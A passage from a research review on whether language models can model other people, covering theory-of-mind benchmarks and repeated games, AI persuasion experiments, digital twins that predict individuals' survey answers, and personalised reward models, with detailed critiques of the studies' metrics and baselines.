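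Some failures remained even when the researchers supplied the beliefs. In the DynToM benchmark, characters' mental states change over several scenes, and each question has seven or eight possible answers. Even with a full table of the mental states, Llama's overall accuracy was 22.0% and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5's was 42.2%. Small models evidently have trouble reasoning from beliefs as well as remembering to consider them. Saxena and colleagues tested no models larger than 20 billion parameters, so their results don't establish what limits frontier models. The baseline also depends on the method, since the same Llama model scored 54.6% on judgment in the original study.

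### Predicting a partner and playing against one

SimpleToM tested models only by asking them questions. In *Theory of Mind Benchmarks are Broken for Large Language Models*, Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025) had models act. They distinguish *literal theory of mind*, the ability to predict what another agent will do, from *functional theory of mind*, the ability to adapt one's own behaviour to that agent. A survey, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), relates this distinction to a more general "knowing-doing gap".

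Riemer and colleagues tested both abilities in repeated games. They measured literal theory of mind by the share of the partner's moves that a model predicted, and functional theory of mind by its *regret* per round:

regret per round = (1/*T*) Σ (*r*\*ₜ − *r*ₜ)

Here *T* is the number of rounds, *r*ₜ is the model's reward in round *t*, and *r*\*ₜ is the reward from the best possible play against that partner. A score of zero means the model played perfectly.

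In one game, rock-paper-scissors, a win earns 1 point, a tie 0 and a loss −1. The partner repeats one move for all 100 rounds, so if that move is rock, a player who always answers with paper earns 100 points. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model predicted 96.8% of such partners' moves. If it had played the best response to each prediction, it would have scored about 95 points. Against rock, wrongly expecting scissors leads it to play rock and tie, which scores 1 point less than winning, while wrongly expecting paper leads it to play scissors and lose, which scores 2 points less. An average loss of 1.5 points on 3.2% of rounds adds up to 4.8 points over the game.

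Its actual regret was 0.971 per round, so it earned about 3 points, compared with an average of 0 for choosing moves at random. In early experiments, Riemer and colleagues had noticed that open models played all three moves about equally often. That is the game's equilibrium strategy, which no opponent can exploit, but it also fails to exploit an opponent who always plays rock.

The two measures are weaker evidence of theory of mind than their names suggest. A program that only counts past moves predicted 97.4% of moves correctly, so a model can score well by continuing a pattern, without attributing any intention to the partner. A simple learning algorithm that tries different moves and keeps those that work had a regret of only 0.083, so low regret doesn't require representing the partner either. Riemer and colleagues accept this because they care whether a system adapts, not how. *Auditing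 Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) sets a stricter standard, under which behaviour must be consistent with holding a model of what others know and want, updating it and using it to decide. Its four games include one about bluffing and one in which two players try to say the same word.

Larger Llama 2 models did not clearly play better. Among the chat versions, regret fell from 0.904 with 7 billion parameters to 0.857 with 70 billion, a difference well within the margin of error, and the base models showed no trend. The newer Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters did much better, with a regret of 0.444 when it answered directly, 0.213 when it reasoned step by step and 0.121 when it also saw three examples of good reasoning. In a coordination game where the players want to match but prefer different outcomes, though, step-by-step reasoning raised its regret from 1.39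 to 2.48.

The researchers also told Llama 3 which move its partner was about to make. It could then have won every round of rock-paper-scissors, but its regret was still 0.238. Better prediction could not have reduced this regret, because the model already had its partner's move and still chose badly.

A reasoning model, a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, showed the opposite pattern. Against partners who repeated one move, it played about as well as the learning algorithm, with a regret of 0.074, but it predicted only 63.7% of their moves. Its regret in rock-paper-scissors rose to 0.906 when the partner followed a tit-for-tat rule. So a model can play well even if it predicts its partner's moves poorly when asked, and a model that plays well against one kind of partner may not play well against another.

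*Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on harder opponents. In its inspection game, an employee chooses whether to work or shirk while an employer chooses whether to inspect. The model or person played the employee for 150 rounds against a program that anticipated the employee's expectations. GPT-5 averaged 26.6 points per round, which was not significantly different from what 67 people earned. GPT-4.1 averaged 18.5, but 27.8 when the prompt asked it to predict the employer's choice before choosing.

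This prompt also helped Gemini 2.0 Flash and a DeepSeek model, even though Gemini predicted worse than chance and DeepSeek no better than chance. Accurate prediction therefore cannot explain their gains. The prompt may have made their play harder to anticipate, since groups that changed their choice more often also earned more. But that correlation comes from only eight groups.

Sohail and colleagues found that GPT-5 outperformed people at rock-paper-scissors against programs of varying sophistication, and that it adjusted how many steps ahead it reasoned. The failures of Llama 2 are therefore a poor guide to what stronger models can do. But playing against a program with a fixed rule and a payoff table leaves out much of what makes people hard to deal with, such as their often unclear aims.

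### What persuasion shows

Changing someone's mind seems to require understanding it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared frontier models with human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a model or person arguing for it, and rated it again. The table shows how much further their ratings moved than after a chat about an unrelated topic. The figures for coached debaters come from the second experiment.

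| Human persuaders | Shift they achieved | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The debaters had chosen the issues, researched them in advance and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. In another experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children.

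Most of this lead seems to come from the volume of information the models provided. They wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the models to human length and speed, their lead over the coached debaters disappeared (0.0 points, 95% interval −1.7 to 1.6). The restricted models could still read and respond to everything the other person wrote, so an ability to understand individuals cannot by itself explain the original lead. They still matched elite debaters, which is impressive, and some of that skill may involve adapting to the person.

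Earlier studies found only modest benefits from size and personalisation. *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (2025) compared messages by 24 models. The largest models were only slightly more persuasive than models a tenth of their size, and the effect of size was no longer significant after adjusting for whether a message was coherent and on topic. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025) tested conversations instead. Persuasion increased by about 1.6 percentage points per tenfold increase in training compute and by less than 1 point with personalisation. Special post-training and better prompts had larger effects.

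The evidence is mixed. In debates run by Francesco Salvi and colleagues (2025), GPT-4 was more persuasive than humans when it had basic personal details about its opponent, but not significantly more persuasive without them. These experiments measure only the value of extra data about a person, because a model without such data can still adapt to what the person says during the conversation.

Personalisation can add little even when people differ. Suppose an argument about cost moves half of an audience by 12 points and the other half by 8, and an argument about fairness does the reverse. Using either argument on everyone produces an average shift of 10 points, while giving each person the argument that suits them produces 12. If extra facts add 4 points to either argument, a persuader who uses them without personalising achieves 14 points, 2 more than one who personalises without them.

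An average shift in opinion is therefore weak evidence that a model understands the person it is talking to. A more direct test would be to have the model forecast, before each conversation, how far that person's rating will move and which argument will move it most, and then check the forecasts person by person.

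## Digital twins: predicting the answers of named individuals

A *digital twin* is a language model that receives detailed data about one real person and answers new questions as that person. Researchers who build twins check their predictions person by person. Companies sell twins as substitutes for survey respondents. Twins also resemble an assistant that has a long record of its user's answers, so their accuracy is a fairly direct test of how well a model can use such a record.

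Researchers usually build a twin without training a model. They put a person's interview transcript or survey answers into a model's prompt, followed by a new question, its answer options and an instruction to answer as this person would. They use the same model for every participant, so twins differ only in these records. The real person answers the same question separately. For a fair test, researchers must keep that answer, and anything that restates it, out of the record. They also need to know how well the same model does with less information about the person.

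### Two-hour interviews

Park, Zou and colleagues recruited 1,052 American adults for *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024). An AI interviewed each of them by voice for about two hours about their life story, work, family and views on society. Participants then answered the core questions of the General Social Survey, took a personality test, played five economic games for real money and took part in five experiments. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview, so the researchers could measure how consistent each person was.

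The first version of the study used GPT-4o and reported 85% accuracy on the General Social Survey. As *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains, this means 85% of the rate at which people repeated their own answers, and twins given only demographic data reached about 70%. For a 2026 revision, Park and colleagues rebuilt the twins with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and reported how often each method picked the person's exact answer. The last column shows that figure divided by people's consistency.

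| Method | Exact matches | Relative to consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% | 44% |
| The sample's most common answer for everybody | 59.3% | 75% |
| Twin with demographic data | 60.4% | 76% |
| Twin with interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Twin with interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

The interview twin's 87% looks less impressive given that always predicting the most common answer scores 75%. The interview closes half of the gap between that baseline and people's own consistency, and the interview and survey answers together close two thirds of it. That is still a large gain, and demographic data alone provide almost none of it.

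Some of the gain comes from finding answers in the transcript. In the interviews, participants state the answer to about one question in ten and give a basis for inferring it for about four in ten. For example, a participant who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. Interview twins did best on questions about background and work, where they matched 80% of participants' answers, while participants matched 86% of their own answers when asked again two weeks later. The twins did worst on confidence in institutions, where they matched 61% and participants matched 74%. Twins given survey answers instead of interviews did better on most attitudes but worse on facts about people's lives.

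More interview material brought quickly diminishing returns. When the researchers deleted a random 80% of each transcript, accuracy fell by only 2.3 points.

In the economic games, by contrast, the twins were about as accurate as simply predicting the average choice for everybody. That simple method had an average error of 0.28 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the twins' errors ranged from 0.27 to 0.29. Twins with the most information did no better than those with only demographic data. People's own choices two weeks later differed from their first ones by 0.21, so there was room for improvement. What people said about themselves helped to predict their survey answers but not their choices in the games.

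Three of the researchers have since co-founded Simile, a company that develops simulations of human behaviour. The interviews remain private, so outsiders can't fully check how much they overlap with the survey. In the revision, however, the researchers report checking all 54,694 pairs of interview and survey questions and dropping 27 survey questions as near-duplicates.

### Twin-2K-500 and nineteen new studies

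Olivier Toubia and colleagues' public dataset, Twin-2K-500, contains the answers of over 2,000 Americans to over 500 questions. Most of the questions come from personality tests, and others cover demographics, reasoning ability, economic preferences, well-known experiments on biases, and prices. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports that digital twins had an accuracy of 72% on questions left out of the record they were given, which is 88% of people's own consistency when answering the same questions twice.

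These percentages are not comparable with those for the interview twins, because a near miss earns partial credit:

accuracy = 1 − (average gap between the twin's answer and the person's) / (range of the scale)

If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or 0.83. A twin that always answers near the middle can therefore never score very low. Toubia and colleagues did not compare their twins with twins that had only demographic data, so the 72% does not show how much the rest of the record contributed. Their test questions also came from well-known studies, which may have been in the model's training data.

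Peng and colleagues, based mainly at Columbia University and including several of the dataset's creators, designed a much harder test. They invited the same participants to 19 new preregistered studies with 164 outcomes, and 1,784 people took part in at least one. Topics included hiring by algorithm, online privacy, luxury goods, hidden fees and the sharing of false news. For each participant, GPT-4.1 received the full Twin-2K-500 record and answered the same new questions. The table compares these twins with three simpler methods. The third column shows accuracy as an average error on a scale from 1 to 7.

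| Method | Accuracy | Average error, 1–7 scale | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 2.2 | 0.001 |
| Model with no personal data | 0.734 | 1.6 | 0.080 |
| Model with demographic data only | 0.746 | 1.5 | 0.145 |
| Model with the full record | 0.748 | 1.5 | 0.197 |

Knowing how people in general answer, with no information about the individual, accounts for 88% of the twins' total gain over random answers. Fourteen demographic facts about the person add another 10%, and the person's hundreds of other answers add the last 2%, which is not statistically significant.

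The full record improved the correlation across people more, but a correlation of 0.197 accounts for only 4% of the variation in people's answers. If both sets of answers follow a bell curve, a twin with the full record can predict which of two people will give the higher answer 56% of the time, compared with 55% for a twin with only demographic data and 50% by chance. The twins' results may also be overstated. The model with no personal data reached 0.080 because participants saw different versions of some questions, so part of the 0.197 may also reflect differences between questions rather than between people.

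Correlation can improve while accuracy stays the same. In an example from the study, two people with similar demographics rate their feeling of lacking control at 2 and 4. Twins given only demographics might answer 3 for both, while twins given the full records might answer 3 and 5. Every twin is one point off, but only the twins with full records put the two people in the right order. In the actual results for this question, the full record raised the correlation from 0.105 to 0.555 and accuracy only from 0.892 to 0.907.

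To test whether the model or the record limited the twins' performance, Peng and colleagues trained a conventional machine-learning method, XGBoost, on other participants' answers to each new question. Even when it was trained on 650 people, with the full record for each, its correlation stayed below 0.29. The twins, which had seen nobody's answers to the new questions, matched the correlation of an XGBoost model trained on about 180 people. XGBoost's low correlation suggests that the record, though very long, contains little information about how people will answer these particular questions. But 0.29 isn't a firm upper limit, because a different algorithm or more training data might extract more.

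### Two correlations

Park and colleagues reported much higher correlations than 0.197. For example, when their twins were given people's interviews, the twins' personality scores had a correlation of 0.83 with people's own scores. Much of the apparent conflict arises because the two teams calculated correlations differently. Park's team correlated each person's answers with their twin's answers across questions, whereas the Columbia team correlated people's answers to each question with their twins' answers across participants.

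Suppose four people answer three questions on a scale from 0 to 10. Each cell of the table shows a person's answer, followed by their twin's answer in brackets.

| | Question A | Question B | Question C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 9 (9) | 6 (6) | 3 (3) |
| Ben | 7 (9) | 4 (6) | 1 (3) |
| Cara | 9 (7) | 6 (4) | 3 (1) |
| Dan | 7 (7) | 4 (4) | 1 (1) |

The correlation along each row is 1, because every twin's answers fall from A to C in the same pattern as the person's. The correlation down each column is 0. On question A, for example, the two people who answered 9 have twins that answered 9 and 7, and so do the two people who answered 7. The twins correctly show that question A gets higher answers than question C, but a table of national averages would show that too.

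The economic games in the study by Park and colleagues show the same pattern in real data. With GPT-4o, the average correlation within a person across the five games was roughly 0.3, while the correlation across people for each game was between 0.03 and 0.12. The twins were therefore mostly right about how the games differ from each other. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (Zhang and Ma, 2026) found a similar gap with six models on 17 tasks from Twin-2K-500. Correlations within a person were medium to large, but correlations across people were mostly below 0.30, and on about half of the tasks they were no higher than chance could produce.

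But the choice of correlation does not explain everything. The first version of the interview study also lists correlations across people for each question of the General Social Survey, and many are well above 0.2. The correlation was 0.84 for political ideology and 0.54 for happiness, and it averaged 0.35 over 13 questions about confidence in institutions. It was only 0.04 for whether a racist should be allowed to give a public speech.

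The remaining difference probably comes from how well the records match the questions. A life-story interview covers many of the subjects in the General Social Survey, whereas personality and reasoning tests have little connection with luxury goods or hiding fees. The results of conventional methods support this explanation. In the interview study, a method related to XGBoost correctly predicted 72.6% of participants' answers from their demographics and other survey answers, compared with 59.3% for always choosing the most common answer. In the mega-study, XGBoost was hardly more accurate with the full record than with demographic data alone. Neither result involves a language model, so the difference between them must come from the data and the way each team scored accuracy.

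### The five distortions

Peng and colleagues describe five systematic differences between twins and people. One, which they call *insufficient individuation*, is that the twins are too similar to each other and to the model without personal data. The twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On a scale from 0 to 1, a twin's answer differed by an average of 0.175 from the answer of the model without personal data and by 0.252 from the real person's answer.

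Low variation is a clear fault if the twins are meant to stand in for a population, but not necessarily if they are meant to forecast individuals. A forecaster with limited information should stay close to the average. If the best achievable correlation is 0.3, the forecasts with the smallest squared error have a standard deviation 0.3 times that of people's answers. In Park and colleagues' study, a conventional method's predictions of General Social Survey answers varied 0.85 times as much as people's actual answers, and the predictions of twins given interviews, survey answers or both varied 0.83 to 0.87 times as much.

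*Stereotyping* means that twins rely too heavily on demographic data. In the mega-study, twins with full records were not significantly more accurate than twins with demographic data, which supports the claim that twins stereotype. The two sets of answers were also only 0.132 apart, but that distance alone is weak evidence. People's answers contain chance variation that the forecasts lack, so two forecasts will often be closer to each other than to the person.

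Richer and more relevant records seem to reduce both problems. In the revised interview study, on 75% of questions demographic twins agreed with a model that had no personal data, but they agreed with the real person on only 61%. Twins with interviews and survey answers agreed with that model on 64% and with the person on 73%. They also agreed with the person slightly more often than they agreed with a demographic prediction.

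Twins in the mega-study were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes, moderate politics and moderate religious attendance, a pattern the researchers call *representation bias*. The training text may include less from other groups. Some of the gap could also arise because people with strong views choose the ends of a scale, further from a typical answer, or because some groups answer less consistently. In Park and colleagues' study, the accuracy of the best-informed twins varied by 2.7 points between education groups and 2.6 between income groups, while people's own consistency varied by 3.5 and 3.9.

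The fourth distortion, *ideological bias*, is a shift of the average answer in one direction. Twins expressed more trust in other people than their human counterparts did, and were more supportive of paying taxes for healthcare and of regulating fees. They were also more accepting of hiring algorithms and found targeted advertising less intrusive. When rating creativity, they marked ideas down for coming from humans. The researchers suggest that such biases could come from the training text, reinforcement learning or the developer's standing instructions to the model. Correlations were also lower on questions with a socially desirable answer.

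The last distortion is *hyper-rationality*, the tendency to predict overly rational choices and overly accurate answers, which also appeared in studies of gambles and factual questions. More personal data did not reduce it in Park and colleagues' economic games.

In the mega-study, the twins sometimes reproduced human biases, but mainly when a well-known study had already documented them. People tend to keep the default option, for example, and the twins showed this tendency strongly in a classic experiment but not in a new one. In another study, the Columbia team asked people how likely they would be to share true and false entertainment headlines. Earlier research on political headlines had found that reminding people about accuracy made them favour true ones. In the new study, the reminders had no reliable effect on the human participants, but they widened the twins' preference for true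 headlines by about 0.4 to 0.6 points on a six-point scale. The model had apparently learned the published finding and applied it to entertainment headlines, where it did not hold.

### Larger and newer models

Newer models have not clearly raised the correlation across people, and none of these studies measured the effect of size on its own. Peng and colleagues repeated their tests with GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and two of Google's Gemini models, including Gemini 3 Pro. None did significantly better than GPT-4.1 on accuracy or correlation. The team used a strict significance threshold to allow for the number of comparisons, so they could have missed a small improvement. Centaur, the model fine-tuned on human choices, did worse than GPT-4.1.

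The highest correlation among the versions tested was 0.232, from GPT-4.1 itself with its *temperature* set to zero. Temperature controls how random a model's choice of words is, and the main tests had used 0.7. Setting it to zero helped more than switching to a newer model.

Zhang and Ma's comparison also shows little benefit from newer models. The accuracy of their six models on Twin-2K-500 ranged only from 67.8% to 72.0%. Two versions of DeepSeek V3 predicted individuals most accurately, ahead of the newer DeepSeek V4-Flash. But V4-Flash reproduced average effects better, matching the human sample on 11 of 16 tests of cognitive bias, compared with 7 for each V3 version. On a second dataset, collected during the COVID-19 pandemic, Google's Gemma 4 with 31 billion parameters had the highest accuracy and the highest correlations of both kinds. It beat an OpenAI model with about four times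 as many parameters, though the two models differ in much more than size.

When Zhang and Ma had models predict people's answers to a personality test, which information the models received mattered more than which model was used. Models given only the most relevant earlier answers predicted nearly as well as those given the full record, while models given only demographic data did much worse.

The best evidence of progress comes from the revised interview study, in which Claude Opus 5.5 correctly predicted a larger share of General Social Survey answers than GPT-4o, by 4.1 percentage points averaged over five kinds of record. The gain was only 0.2 points larger with interviews and survey answers than with demographic data (95% interval −0.1 to 0.6), so the study provides little evidence that the newer model is better at working out what an individual thinks from a detailed record.

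Greater consistency could explain most of the 4.1 points. When Park and colleagues ran the interview twins twice, GPT-4o repeated its answer 79% of the time and Opus 5.5 96%. If a model's usual answer is right 70% of the time, but in one case out of ten it gives a different answer that is right only 30% of the time, its accuracy falls to 66%. After a statistical correction for inconsistency in both the twins and the people, the two models' correlations with people's answers on the survey were indistinguishable. The researchers had also changed the prompts between versions, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the model.

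Personality predictions improved more, with gains of 0.06 to 0.19 in the correlation within a person. Predictions of choices in the games did not improve consistently, and those based on interviews got worse. Opus 5.5 also exaggerated the effects of the five experiments more than GPT-4o did. With interviews, its estimates were typically 5.2 times as large as the real effects, compared with 3.3 times for GPT-4o.

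Here too, training on the task made up for a model's smaller size. Given the interviews and survey answers, Alibaba's Qwen3.5 with 27 billion parameters matched 69.0% of people's answers to the General Social Survey, about 4 percentage points below Opus 5.5. After fine-tuning on other participants' records and their answers to the same questions, it matched 75.2%, more than Opus 5.5. Fine-tuning with demographic data instead of the full records brought it to only 62.2%.

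## Predicting what one user prefers from an AI system

An AI assistant has to predict which of its possible replies its user would prefer. A standard reward model gives a reply the same score for every user, so researchers have developed several ways to adapt reward models to a particular person. It is still unclear whether larger models do this better. Two studies reached opposite conclusions, and neither tested its models on choices that users had made.

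### Adapting a reward model to one user

The simplest method puts some of the user's past choices in a language model's prompt, each with the request, the reply the user preferred and the one they rejected. The model then has to infer what these choices have in common and predict which of two new replies the user would prefer.

Other methods have a model write down what it infers about the user. In SynthesizeMe (Michael Ryan and colleagues, 2025), a language model proposes explanations for a user's choices and turns them into a short description of the person. This description goes into the prompt with the most informative past choices. *P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) has the model write a new profile for each request, because the same person may want brief answers while driving and more expressive ones in casual conversation. The model converts the profile into weighted criteria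 and scores each reply against them.

A user's tastes can also take the form of a list of numbers, or vector. In LoRe, a method by Bose and colleagues (2025), the reward that user *u* assigns to reply *A* is

*r*ᵤ(*A*) = *w*ᵤ₁*f*₁(*A*) + … + *w*ᵤₖ*f*ₖ(*A*)

The scores *f* are the same for everyone, but the weights *w*ᵤ differ by user. Suppose *f*₁ measures brevity and *f*₂ warmth. One user's weights are 2 and 0.5, and another's are −1 and 0.5. If reply A scores 1 on brevity and 0 on warmth, and reply B the reverse, the first user's rewards for A and B are 2 and 0.5, so the Bradley-Terry formula gives an 82% chance that this user prefers A. For the second user, the chance is 18%. The average of the two users' weights would give 50% for both.

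LoRe doesn't allow negative weights. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) does, and it splits each user's weights into a population average and a personal deviation. Setting all the deviations to zero shows how much they contribute to accuracy.

All these methods need choices that researchers can trace to the same person. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) provides them for 1,500 people from 75 countries. Participants first filled in a survey about their background and how they wanted an AI to behave. They then talked to various language models, often about values or controversial subjects, and rated the replies from 1 to 100, with no guidelines on what counts as a good reply. A pseudonymous ID links each rating to the person's survey answers.

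PRISM's main weakness is that it has few choices per person. In the part that Eldagla and colleagues used for testing, the median user had 15 preference pairs. They also used Community Alignment, a larger dataset from five countries, and selected 200 users with a median of 225 pairs.

### A benchmark without users' choices

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses StackExchange questions that came with an explanation of what the person needed. A language model had already extracted criteria from each explanation, and human annotators had checked them. Google's Gemini 3 Flash then wrote one answer that met the criteria and another that avoided them. A reward model is correct if it ranks the first answer higher. The benchmark has 2,830 such pairs on arts, lifestyle and society.

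Gemini 3 Flash had the best result in any of these areas, 75.94% on lifestyle questions. The table shows the average over the three areas for families of reward models that came in several sizes, given in billions of parameters (B).

| Family | Accuracy from smallest to largest |
|---|---|
| InternLM2 | 1.8B: 54.4%, 7B: 70.9%, 20B: 65.9% |
| mR3 | 4B: 65.7%, 8B: 66.0%, 14B: 63.8% |
| R3 | 4B: 65.9%, 8B: 68.1%, 14B: 69.6% |
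| RM-R1 | 7B: 67.4%, 14B: 67.8% |
| Skywork V2 | 1B: 66.9%, 3B: 66.8%, 8B: 68.5% |

Ma and colleagues conclude that personalisation does not depend directly on model capacity. They point out that in all three areas, InternLM2 did worse with 20 billion parameters than with 7 billion, and mR3 did worse with 14 billion than with 8 billion. InternLM2's drop of 5 points is too large to be sampling error, but mR3's drop of about 2 points could be. In the other three families, the largest model did best on average. The results suggest that performance does improve with size, but only slightly and irregularly.

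But the results provide almost no evidence of how well these models can represent a user, because the models received only the question and the two answers, without the user's profile. They could still beat chance because many of the criteria describe what most people would want. In one example, the better answer advises someone with a problem at work to talk to their supervisor. Annotators also rated the answers that met the criteria higher for general helpfulness, at about 4.9 out of 5 compared with 4.4 for the others.

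The benchmark's labels also come from how Gemini wrote the answers, since the people who asked the questions never chose between them. That may have given Gemini an advantage in judging the answers, and its average of 74.6% was almost 4 points above the next best model's. When Gemini received the true criteria, it was right 98% to 99% of the time. This shows only that Gemini can tell which answer it wrote to fit the criteria, although Ma and colleagues treat it as an upper bound. People's own choices may be much less predictable.

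Each user also contributes only one question to the benchmark. There are therefore no earlier choices to inform a learned vector, and the results cannot show whether a model predicts the same person consistently across requests.

In a separate test, Ma and colleagues added a profile to the input, containing up to ten earlier questions by the same person with their explanations. This lowered accuracy. Standard reward models learn only from requests and replies, so they aren't trained to use a person's history. If someone who once asked about noisy neighbours now wants advice on buying a guitar, a reward model might treat the old question as part of the new one and give a lower score to an answer that doesn't mention neighbours. To use the history well, it would have to infer that this person may want a quiet instrument.

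The researchers trained a separate model to make such inferences. From the question and profile, it wrote a list of likely criteria, such as "can be played quietly", which a reward model can compare directly with each answer. With these lists, accuracy returned to the level without a profile and often exceeded it. However, the model was trained on about 24,000 other questions paired with their true criteria, so it may have learned only what people who ask a given kind of question usually want. To test whether knowing about the individual helped, the researchers would need to compare it with a model that writes criteria from the question alone.

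They also trained personalised reward models on top of Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters. Adding a profile improved 12 of 15 results for the 8-billion model but only 5 of 15 for the 3-billion one. This might mean that larger models use profiles better, but the 8-billion model also often had more room to improve. With the simplest training method and no profile, it averaged 59%, compared with 70% for the smaller one.

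Accuracy on the benchmark also poorly predicted how useful a reward model was. In a test where six reward models each picked the best of 16 answers, the smallest InternLM2 model had the lowest benchmark accuracy, but its picks met the users' criteria second best.

### Recognising an author's style

*PersRM-R1* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports a clear trend of larger models predicting personal preferences better. The researchers gave language models a sample of someone's writing and asked which of two other texts matched it better. On news articles, Qwen2.5 scored 77.6% with 7 billion parameters, 82.3% with 14 billion and 86.4% with 32 billion. Llama 3.1 scored 77.3% with 8 billion and 94.3% with 70 billion.

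Their datasets don't contain preferences, though. One has news articles by 50 authors, and the other has emails, essays, blogs and similar texts by 21. The "preferred" text in each pair is either another text by the same author or a copy of the author's text with up to six words replaced by synonyms. The alternative is a text by someone else, a loosely related text from a language model or a model's imitation of the author. A model can do well by recognising vocabulary and sentence structure. The main test set covers only five authors.

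A person's writing style doesn't reliably show what they want from an assistant. Someone who writes long, rambling emails may well want short replies. The study shows that larger models are better at recognising an author, which might help an assistant draft messages in its user's voice.

### Real choices at two model sizes

Zhang and colleagues tested the same two Llama models on choices by 720 PRISM users. Their model was given three of each user's earlier choices. In the table, "prompted" models were not trained on such choices, while "fine-tuned" models were trained on other PRISM data.

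| Method | 8 billion | 70 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted, nothing about the user | 52.0% | 54.0% |
| Prompted, past choices | 56.2% | 57.1% |
| Prompted, SynthesizeMe profile | 54.7% | 58.2% |
| Prompted, profile written for each request | 58.3% | 61.6% |
| Fine-tuned, nothing about the user | 63.3% | 63.4% |
| Fine-tuned, SynthesizeMe profile | 62.8% | 63.7% |
| P-GenRM | 65.3% | 66.2% |

Increasing the number of parameters almost ninefold added 0.2 to 3.5 points, similar to the gain of 1 to 2 points for general reward models. But the same increase in size added 17 points on Li and colleagues' news articles.

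On PRISM, the larger prompted model gained more accuracy than the smaller one from written profiles of the user, but less from the user's raw past choices. Past choices raised accuracy by 4.2 points at 8 billion parameters and 3.1 at 70 billion. A SynthesizeMe profile raised it by 2.7 and 4.2 points, and a profile written for each request by 6.3 and 7.6. The same pattern appeared among 131 users of Chatbot Arena. But each difference between sizes on PRISM is only about as large as its standard error, so these differences may be chance.

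The profile written for each request also had an advantage over the other methods because its prompt included the user's own statement of how they wanted the AI to behave. In a smaller test with OpenAI's o3 model, adding these statements raised accuracy from 62.4% to 64.2%, while adding demographic data raised it to 63.3%. Asking users what they want can sometimes be as informative as inferring a profile from their choices.

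Fine-tuning made a bigger difference than size. The 8-billion-parameter P-GenRM did slightly better than o3, a much more capable general model, even when o3 wrote a profile for each request and reached 63.9% accuracy. Most of P-GenRM's accuracy above chance came from learning what PRISM users prefer in general. A fine-tuned model that had no information about the individual user scored 13.3 points above chance, compared with 15.3 for P-GenRM.

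### Whether the user's own record helps

Zhang and colleagues have some evidence that P-GenRM uses personal information. Its accuracy on PRISM fell from 65.3% to 57.7% when it scored replies using the records of eight similar users instead of the user's own. Some of that drop may come from losing information about the subject of the conversation, because a user's record can include earlier turns of the same dialogue. Those turns could help predict the next choice without revealing any lasting taste.

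The profiles in the paper's examples are not very personal. When one user asked for music recommendations, the model gave the most weight to helpfulness, followed by factual accuracy and clear writing. When the same user asked about moral responsibility, the model's top three were again these qualities, which almost anyone would want in a reply.

Eldagla and colleagues found no benefit from personal information. On Community Alignment, an existing reward model predicted 64% of choices correctly, and learning the population's shared preferences raised this to 67%. Adding each person's deviations from those preferences changed accuracy by −0.07 points, with a standard deviation of 0.19. The deviations didn't help on PRISM either. LoRe did worse than the existing reward model. It was right on 99.5% of the pairs it had trained on but only 61% of new ones, so it had mostly memorised choices. Its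 developers had published higher accuracies, but told Eldagla and colleagues that a bug in the data preparation had affected those figures.

The researchers tested whether their method could find personal tastes by creating artificial users with strong, conflicting preferences. Weights fitted to each artificial user predicted 91% of that user's choices, compared with 52% for weights fitted to all the artificial users together. The method also recovered an artificial preference they had added to the PRISM data. It should therefore have found any tastes of this kind in real users that were equally strong and consistent.

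The method could still have missed weaker tastes. It can only reweight features computed by an existing 8-billion-parameter reward model, which had learned to give one score for everybody. That training may have removed information about features on which people differ. The studies also differ in which users they included. Zhang and colleagues used a version of PRISM that Ryan and colleagues had filtered for choices that seemed suited to personalisation, while Eldagla and colleagues kept all the users in the standard split. Personal information would help more in the filtered data.

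### Examples, consistency and capacity

Too few examples per user is the most obvious explanation for the modest accuracy, but it can't explain everything. On Chatbot Arena, P-GenRM's accuracy was 59.8% with one past choice per user, 64.6% with two, 72.7% with three and 72.5% with four. With one or two, it did worse than a fine-tuned model given no information about the user (67.2%), so a little personal data can lower accuracy. Eldagla and colleagues found the same when they fitted new users' deviations from the shared preferences. Five choices lowered accuracy by 1.2 points, and even 50 did not raise it above the level of the shared preferences. Personal deviations also didn't help the users who had more than 200 choices.

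Another study trained a separate reward model for each user. Zhang and He (2026), in *Test-Time Personalization*, generated as many as 30 texts per request and had a reward model pick one. They counted a text as good if it shared many words and phrases with what the user had really written, so this again measures resemblance to an author rather than preference. The expected gain from picking among *N* texts is roughly

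gain ≈ *ρσ*√(2 ln *N*)

where *σ* is the spread of the texts' true scores and *ρ* is the correlation between predicted and true scores. With *N* = 30, a perfect reward model gains about 2.6*σ*, and one with a correlation of 0.4 gains about 1.0*σ*.

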